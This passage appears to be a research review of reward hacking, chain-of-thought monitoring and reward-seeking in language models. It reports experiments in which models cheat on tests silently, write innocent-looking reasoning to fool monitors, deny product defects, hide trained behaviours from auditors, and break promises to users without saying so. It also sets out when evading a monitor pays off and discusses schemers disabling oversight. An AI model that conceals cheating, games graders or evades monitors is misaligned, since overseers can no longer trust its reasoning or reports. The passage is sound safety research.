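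### Dropping the behaviour or dropping the mention

Suppose a model attempts programming tasks, and each attempt is an honest try, a cheat that the reasoning mentions, or a silent cheat. As in the method Lambert describes, training maximises expected reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. With the usual measure of distance, the best policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

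π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward. A penalty of c for mentioning cheating multiplies the weight of every open cheat by exp(−c/β). It does not change the weight of honest attempts or silent cheats.

In a made-up example, the starting model is honest 60% of the time, cheats openly 36% of the time and cheats silently 4% of the time. Cheats pass the tests more often than honest attempts, and this advantage multiplies the weight of both kinds of cheat by 20. The weights are then 60 for honest attempts, 720 for open cheats and 80 for silent cheats.

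| Attempt | Starting model | Trained on test results | Trained with a large penalty on mentions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 7% | 43% |
| Cheats and mentions it | 36% | 84% | almost 0% |
| Cheats silently | 4% | 9% | 57% |

The penalty reduces total cheating from 93% of attempts to 57%, but a developer who relies on the reasoning would conclude that cheating had disappeared. With or without the penalty, there are 80 silent cheats for every 60 honest attempts. That ratio depends on how often the model cheated silently to begin with and on how much reward cheating earns. If cheating earned no more reward than honest work, silent cheats would make up only about 6% of attempts under the same penalty.

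Under gradient descent, a low score makes everything in a response less likely, including the cheating program and the words "let's cheat". But the same program also appears after reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, where it earns full points, while the words are always penalised. We therefore expect the words to decline faster than the cheating. But open and silent cheating probably share many parameters, so penalising one could reduce the other too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help separate these effects in real training runs.

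### Google's training run

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

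If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent cheats rising from about 11 to about 46 and open ones falling only from about 89 to about 80. Words associated with cheating declined much more steeply than open cheats did, perhaps because the model also used fewer of these words in the cheats it did mention.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The penalty might also have slowed the growth of cheating, as in the made-up example, but comparing mentions can't show whether it did. Google gives the run as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

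According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had already shown that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can make bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it (Baker and colleagues, 2025).

Anwar's team had produced the effect in small models in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). In one experiment, a model earned reward for solving hard mathematics problems, but the checker also accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor read the reasoning for signs of cheating, and its verdict counted toward the reward. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a cheating answer.

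*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a similar experiment on programming. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could see two of the three tests for each problem and was rewarded for passing those two. After training against a monitor, one version of the model cheated in 86.3% of its attempts. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other attempts, so it was less likely to flag an attempt when the model had cheated. The researchers chose this version because it concealed its cheating well, so these figures do not show how often such training ends this way.

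### Concealment without a penalty on reasoning

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct pressure on it, but models can still learn to leave things out of their reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which researchers penalised a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated in a certain way. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though the penalty applied only to the answer. The same network writes both, so a habit learned in one can easily carry over to the other.

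A model can also learn concealment from documents. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026) in which a customer-support model learned from documents to hide product defects. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and developers who would shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward or penalty applied to the reasoning. The model still learned to make its strategy harder to read. When a product had a defect, the model denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

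Even the training term that keeps a model close to its starting point may encourage silent cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's study of reward hacking. The reward depended on passing the tests and using the required format, with no penalty for mentioning a cheat. Some models nevertheless worked towards an honest solution in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat. In two comparisons, this happened more often when the term had a larger weight (β), although one of the models cheated at similar rates under both settings and had been told that its reasoning must match its output.

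A plausible explanation is that the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so a larger β discourages such writing. It also discourages programs that cheat, but those earn reward for passing the tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that silent cheating may instead reflect memorisation. They ran too few comparisons to be sure that β was responsible.

### Where the misbehaviour appears

AISI was reproducing *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told models about particular cheats, either in the prompt or through training documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned on unrelated tests. They found that the documents alone did not cause this misalignment, which suggests that the cheating did.

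AISI's results are less clear on this point. In two of its four models, misalignment rose after training on documents describing the cheats, before any reinforcement learning. The team had about 70,000 of these documents and did not mix them with ordinary text. It also changed the grading to exclude gibberish and confused answers, which the original tests had sometimes counted as misaligned in small models.

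The measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the test. One of AISI's worst models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of one set of questions and 5.5% of another. In a scenario where it could frame a colleague, it misbehaved 65% of the time, and a second training run of the same model misbehaved 39% of the time. A developer who only asked these models questions would have greatly underestimated the problem, and safety training that scored only such answers would have had little misbehaviour to correct.

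The 65% figure overstates what the model learned from cheating, because a version trained without the opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned. The evidence is stronger for a larger Olmo model, whose average rate rose significantly above that of its comparison model. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help in AISI's experiments, and models trained with it had the highest rates on two of the tests.

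Telling a model that it was being tested reduced misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well. In one of the scenarios, the graders scored a model's behaviour as aligned whenever its reasoning explicitly mentioned a test. But the samples were small, and Golechha and colleagues are not confident in the effect.

### When the behaviour goes too

A penalty on stated intentions should work better when the model can't carry out the behaviour without writing about it. People do long multiplication more reliably on paper than in their heads, and a model may similarly need to write out a complicated plan to follow it. If so, it would have to give up the plan to avoid mentioning it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), whom Anwar and colleagues cite, argue that reasoning tends to be faithful in tasks that require it.

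This protection is probably getting weaker. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers report about their own models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could complete far more tasks without written reasoning and was substantially better than its predecessors at controlling the content of its reasoning. Anthropic found a slight increase in such control in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the length of the reasoning, but Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more control than any other current model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also concludes that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

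A model that can hide something will not necessarily do so. Davies and Bearman point out that it would also have to hide it without doing worse on its task. But a penalty on what the model writes rewards hiding it while still doing the task well.

Anwar and colleagues found a way to make both cheating and concealment less common, by rewarding reasoning that helps predict the answer. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning z and answer o. An attempt scores

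(1 / length of o) · [ log π(o | x, z) − log (average of π(o | x, z′) over the reasoning z′ from all the attempts) ]

The score is high if an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Suppose one of four attempts produces a program that has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the score before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the program were equally likely after all four, the score would be zero. A program that cheats after a description of an honest solution will usually score poorly, because the description does little to predict it. Unlike a penalty on mentions, this reward distinguishes silent cheats from honest attempts.

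A model could raise its score by learning to use innocent phrases as code for particular cheats. To discourage this, the researchers limited how much training could change the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning.

Training the concealing programming model this way cut its cheating rate from 86.3% to 26.6% and raised the share of attempts that solved the problem from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other attempts. Undetected cheats therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning had much less effect. The model still cheated 64.4% of the time, and the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheats.

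Monitoring can improve because a model reveals what it was already doing or because it does something else. The paper calls the first revelation and the second replacement. To separate them, the researchers had one version of the model write programs from the other version's reasoning. Most of the gain in correct solutions came from replacement. The old model could already turn the new kind of reasoning into correct programs, so training had led the model to use an existing ability more often.

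The customer-support model also improved. After the training, it denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials.

This is the best evidence here that training can remove a concealed behaviour along with the concealment, but the training rewarded informative reasoning and did not penalise cheating. In the earlier paper, adding a similar reward while still training against a monitor reduced both cheating and deception of the monitor. So training against a monitor need not lead to concealment if another part of the reward counteracts that pressure. But all of these models had learned to conceal in experiments, and nobody knows whether the improvement would survive further training. Gray Swan measured low cheating rates in OpenAI's newest models, but penalties may not be responsible for them.

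### Searching for a goal the model does not state

If a model has learned not to state a goal, auditors have to look for it in other ways. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

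One technique from that experiment has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another has it continue plain text that is not formatted as a conversation. Both can expose a goal because the model learned to conceal it when replying as an assistant, and that habit may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it.

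At first, many of the models admitted to their behaviours when asked. So the researchers trained them on conversations with the admissions removed, and for half of the models they also penalised the original admissions, which made admissions rarer still. All the models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama. This was partly by design, since the training also included demonstrations of the behaviours, but it shows that a model can keep a behaviour while learning not to admit it.

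The investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model, could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. It easily found behaviours such as flattery, which appeared in ordinary replies even though the models no longer admitted to them. Asking the models to continue plain text raised the success rate to 58.0%, but only when another model generated a varied set of texts to continue. When the investigator had to write these texts itself, it often didn't use the technique.

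Tools that read or alter a network's internal activity were less useful overall, though some helped in particular cases. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into interpretable features, helped the investigator identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the same tool found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Pushing the models' internal activity towards honesty made matters worse, because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

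The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had trained on the edited conversations without the penalty for admissions, and 22.2% for models that had learned from examples and received the penalty. Describing a behaviour in the training text seems to make it easier to find later, perhaps because the model has learned words for it that it can reproduce. Part of the advantage may be specific to the text-continuation tool, which suits models trained on documents.

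None of the tools raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation, and most lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real cases could be even harder, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that might be absent when a goal emerges gradually over long training.

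## Does training favour systems that pursue the reward itself?

Over long training, a system could gradually develop the goal of scoring well with the grader. Developers can remove most proxies by varying the training situations, as Shah and colleagues did when they moved the coins in CoinRun. But more variety does not remove this goal, because every training environment has a grader, and a system that competently does whatever the grader scores highly will do well in all of them.

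Greater variety may even help this proxy by eliminating other proxies. When the grader rewards exactly what the designers intended, a system that pursues the score does as well as one that pursues the intended objective. It does better when the grader makes a mistake, unless it misjudges what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that current models misjudge their graders, but that further training usually reduces such errors.

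A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in everyday use. A CoinRun agent can earn full reward without representing the scoring rule, so high reward alone does not make a model a reward-seeker. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may be following a narrow habit, in which case it is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeker can also behave impeccably for as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

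Some models already reason about their graders without being asked to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes an example from a checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a copy saved partway through training. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained stray metadata mentioning a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, an early and a late o3 checkpoint mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%.

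A model can also keep track of its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, behaved differently and earned less training reward when its internal representation of the grader was suppressed. This suggests that the model used the representation to earn reward, but not that it would side with the grader against its developers.

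### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motivations a trained system will have. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation in the network that influences what the system does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish in front of it. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded actions. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore predict what a system will be like after training by asking which patterns would cause their own influence to grow.

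Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph of causes and effects is:

agent's actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

A pattern has "influence in deployment" if it still shapes what the agent does once people are using it. To judge how strongly training will favour a motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing it would also lead to influence.

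An agent can pursue something that usually rises with its reward but does not produce that reward. Suppose the agent wants a high reward figure in the training log. Passing tests raises both the logged figure and the reward used in training, so if the agent can only write programs, training will strengthen the behaviour this motivation produces. If the agent learns to edit the log directly, it can raise the figure without earning any reward, and training will no longer favour the motivation. How strongly training favours a motivation can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

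Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward under this graph. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that influence would later help them achieve, such as long-term power, so they seek reward as a means. *Kludges* combine narrower motives, such as wanting to pass the tests, including faulty ones, and wanting to please the reward model, which together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

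All of these can produce the same behaviour throughout training, and so earn the same reward, but they would lead a system to act differently later. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had a real chance of success. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to earn approval. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or act incoherently in situations where none of its motives applied.

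Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal". If that reasoning never changes what the system does in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. On the other hand, scheming might be more likely because many long-term goals would lead to it, while few goals amount to fitness-seeking. But counting goals is weak evidence unless the network is about equally likely to learn each of them, and the experiments on inductive bias suggest that networks are much more likely to learn some solutions than others.

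Whether a kludge of separate motives could compete with a system that seeks reward depends on how varied the training is. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each may be enough. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge may have no suitable motive, whereas a system that seeks reward can try to work out what will earn it. Each time it succeeds, training strengthens this more general motivation.

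Redwood Research also notes that seeking "reward" can mean several things. Training usually strengthens an action according to its return, which is the discounted reward that follows it, so a system might care about the return on its current action instead of the reward for the whole episode. When developers give a single reward at the end of the episode, as they often do with language models, the two motivations lead to the same behaviour. A system that cared only about the return on its current action would find it harder to carry out a long plan against its developers, because its goal would change with each action.

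A third possibility is an influence-seeker, which gives up reward when that helps it stay in use. Developers could look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about current reward should take the offer if it believes them. An influence-seeker would refuse, because accepting might stop the developers from deploying it. If developers kept training until no model took the offer, they might end up with an influence-seeker or a reward-seeker that had learned not to believe them.

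### What could favour the intended goal?

A system that pursues the intended objective earns less than the maximum whenever the grader rewards something else. But the loss may be small, and the system may have started out much more likely to pursue that objective than to seek reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian inference, where the result depends on the prior probabilities as well as the evidence.

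A made-up example shows how the initial odds and grading errors interact. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the intended motivation over reward-seeking. Each episode in which the grader rewards a shortcut multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.1, and each correctly scored episode leaves them unchanged. After 49 faulty episodes, reward-seeking becomes the more likely outcome. This is true whether the run has 100 episodes or 100,000, because correct scores don't restore the original odds. Gradient descent doesn't select between whole motivations in this way, but the example shows why a low error rate is not very reassuring in a long training run.

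The example also assumes that the system tries the shortcuts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Pretraining can therefore help protect the intended goal, because a language model that imitates decent human conduct may never attempt some of the cheats that would be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without having tried certain kinds of reward hacking.

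Developers can also make that goal easier to learn by describing it in the training text, or reduce the advantage of reward-seeking. One way to reduce the advantage is inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits a shortcut so that a model that follows instructions can take it too and earn the same reward. In the made-up example, the multiplier then falls from 1.1 to 1. Redwood Research accepts that inoculation prompting can bring aligned motivations close to the maximum, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

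Developers test a trained model and may change the training if they dislike the results. This favours models with the intended goal if the tests reveal a model's real motivation. It can also favour schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to pass the tests.

### How a written rule can become an obstacle

Developers often respond to a flawed score by writing rules and penalising violations. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor detects a violation.

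Let R be the reward for completing the mission. Let q be the agent's chance of completing it while respecting the rule, and q′ its chance if it breaks the rule. The monitor detects a violation with probability p, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule then earns more on average when

(q′ − q) · R > p · c

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the mission and loses 2 if the monitor catches it breaking the rule. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, it adds 0.4 to the expected reward for the mission. The violation therefore increases the total expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. If the penalty doubles, this threshold falls to one in ten. The agent can also make violations worthwhile by learning to avoid detection.

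Baum argues that when breaking a rule is rewarded, training can favour systems that treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what the developers intended. Suppose the rule is "do not search the internet for the answer". An agent that treats it as evidence will infer that the developers want to see the agent's own work, so it will also not use an answer file that someone forgot to delete. An agent that treats the rule as an obstacle will avoid searches that the monitor can detect and look for another source. Similarly, Kouremetis found that warnings against cheating led some models to switch from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, although the study did not establish why.

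This argument requires the agent to understand the rule, and an agent that understands it better may avoid the penalty more effectively. However, the inequality shows only which policy earns more reward. Training might not find that policy, just as it might not find a shortcut that the model never tries.

### Is reward a target or just a training signal?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake. In the simplest update rule, the return determines how strongly training reinforces an action, but it need not be among the network's inputs. Reward for picking up rubbish therefore strengthens the computations that recognise and reach for rubbish. Turner considers it a mistake to treat the reward function, which is a tool for shaping the policy, as a description of what the agent will want.

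Turner also argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, before the system had learned what reward was. People similarly come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because pretraining teaches them about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's reasoning already includes what would earn reward, training can strengthen that habit like any other. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

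Turner still distinguishes pursuing reward from most of what people call reward hacking. An agent that writes the expected answers into its program passes the tests in an unintended way, but it may care about passing tests and not about reward. By Turner's criterion, a system pursues reward if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that makes this choice in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks and also tries to influence the reward signal. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

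*When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the update rule alone does not determine what the network learns. Turner's argument concerns model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. But such a method can train a network that learns to plan for reward, if planning works well in the training environments, and a method that does plan can produce a system that does not optimise reward. The outcome depends on details such as the data, the environments and the amount of computing power.

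This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the strongest part of Turner's case, which is that using a reward in training is not evidence that the trained system wants the reward. The behavioural selection model is consistent with this point. It treats reward as a cause of a motivation's influence, and it is used to work out which motivations would produce rewarded behaviour. A habit such as closing every bracket in a program counts as a motivation in this model, even though it involves no thought of reward.

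A more serious problem for the model is path dependence. If the grader catches and penalises an agent's first clumsy attempts at a cheat, the agent may avoid that kind of cheat for the rest of training, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. The order of events would then explain the agent's final motivation better than a comparison of maximum rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model will not predict much if path dependence is strong.

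The model also leaves out reflection. A capable system might examine its own motives, find that they conflict, and decide which to keep. Systems that share memories could also pass ideas to one another, as people do through culture. The model's proponents acknowledge that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. In that case, the system might eventually act on a different motivation from the one that did well in training.

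### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

We cannot tell from these arguments how much real models pursue the grader's approval. Ordinary tests don't help much either, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike when the same behaviour serves both their goals. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might not have believed it, because the beliefs they wanted to instil were false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insisted on a particular way of writing loops. The model might also have recognised the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users after reasoning that graders would reward this, so it was apparently trying to please a grader.

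The researchers instead trained models on documents that presented the claims as fact. The documents, which included academic papers, news articles and internal memos, described what each party preferred or rewarded, with about 10 million tokens per party. They contained no examples of an AI acting on this information, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

A belief about the grader alone would have made the results ambiguous. A list comprehension is a compact alternative to a loop for building a list in Python. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The team saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support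 EU law, and adopted comprehensions.

Each model therefore received two opposing beliefs. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. For most results the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a feature that already appears in 98% of programs can gain at most two percentage points.

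The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The features were choices between comprehensions and loops, single and double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices had a right answer, so a shift in style would not reflect a judgement about which program was better.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original GPT-OSS-120b already leaned that way, and training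 had worked least well for the version meant to please users.

### What happened as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of the four parties, with three features and both directions of belief for each pair.

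The later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and the EU regulation, on average across 14 coding evaluations. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, the gaps between the two parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents, since that should have strengthened the effect of every party's preferences.

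The increase was large on short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks. The researchers do not know why. The latter two sets might provoke less reward-seeking, or the models might have recalled the documents less often during those tasks.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested a conflict between honesty and completing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In Broken Promises, a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its programming task.

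| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and did not tell the user it had broken the promise. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, but the rates in the table do not depend on the model's written reasoning. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

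The 9% and 87% results together suggest that the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In the 9% condition, the documents said that the leadership wanted the task completed, yet the late checkpoint usually kept its promise. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model valued honesty.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The opposite belief caused the large drop. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, and the researchers suspect this is because both drew attention to honesty and promise-keeping. The gap between the two conditions is therefore better evidence of reward-seeking than either rate alone.

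This behaviour would not meet Turner's criterion either. The model broke its promise in order to complete the task, so it did not choose reward over completion, and it did not tamper with the reward signal. The odd-number example comes closer, because the model gave up the requested task for a supposed reward, but it is a single transcript that the researchers selected. A model can be highly sensitive to its grader without pursuing reward for its own sake. For instance, it might seek approval to avoid being modified. The study's definition deliberately covers both cases.

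### Learning to cheat and siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them. For list comprehensions in short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood independently had the impression that GPT-OSS-120b had become reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

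The documents did not mention editing test files, and the choice between loops and comprehensions has nothing to do with cheating. The training therefore seems to have taught GPT-OSS-120b something more general than one trick, perhaps to find out what the grader rewards and then provide it.

This broader tendency does not have to show up as general misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two models to cheat and found almost no broad misalignment. If their models resembled Redwood's, they may have become much more responsive to graders while still behaving well on tests that seemed to reward good behaviour. This is a guess, because nobody has yet measured both responsiveness to graders and broad misalignment in the same models.

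### How far the finding extends

The o3 results come from a single training run, and safety training might have reduced the gap. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training might instead teach a reward-seeker which behaviour graders reward in safety tests. The experiment did not test either possibility. Most of the tasks were also short, so the study provides little evidence about how models would behave on projects lasting days.

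The method has weaknesses too. Training a model on millions of tokens of invented documents may change more than the intended belief. Documents about one party may be more convincing than those about another, although this would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. A more capable model might also detect that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preference.

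One attempt to reproduce the trend has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking as o3's did, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training method extensively before the measurements became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either explanation.
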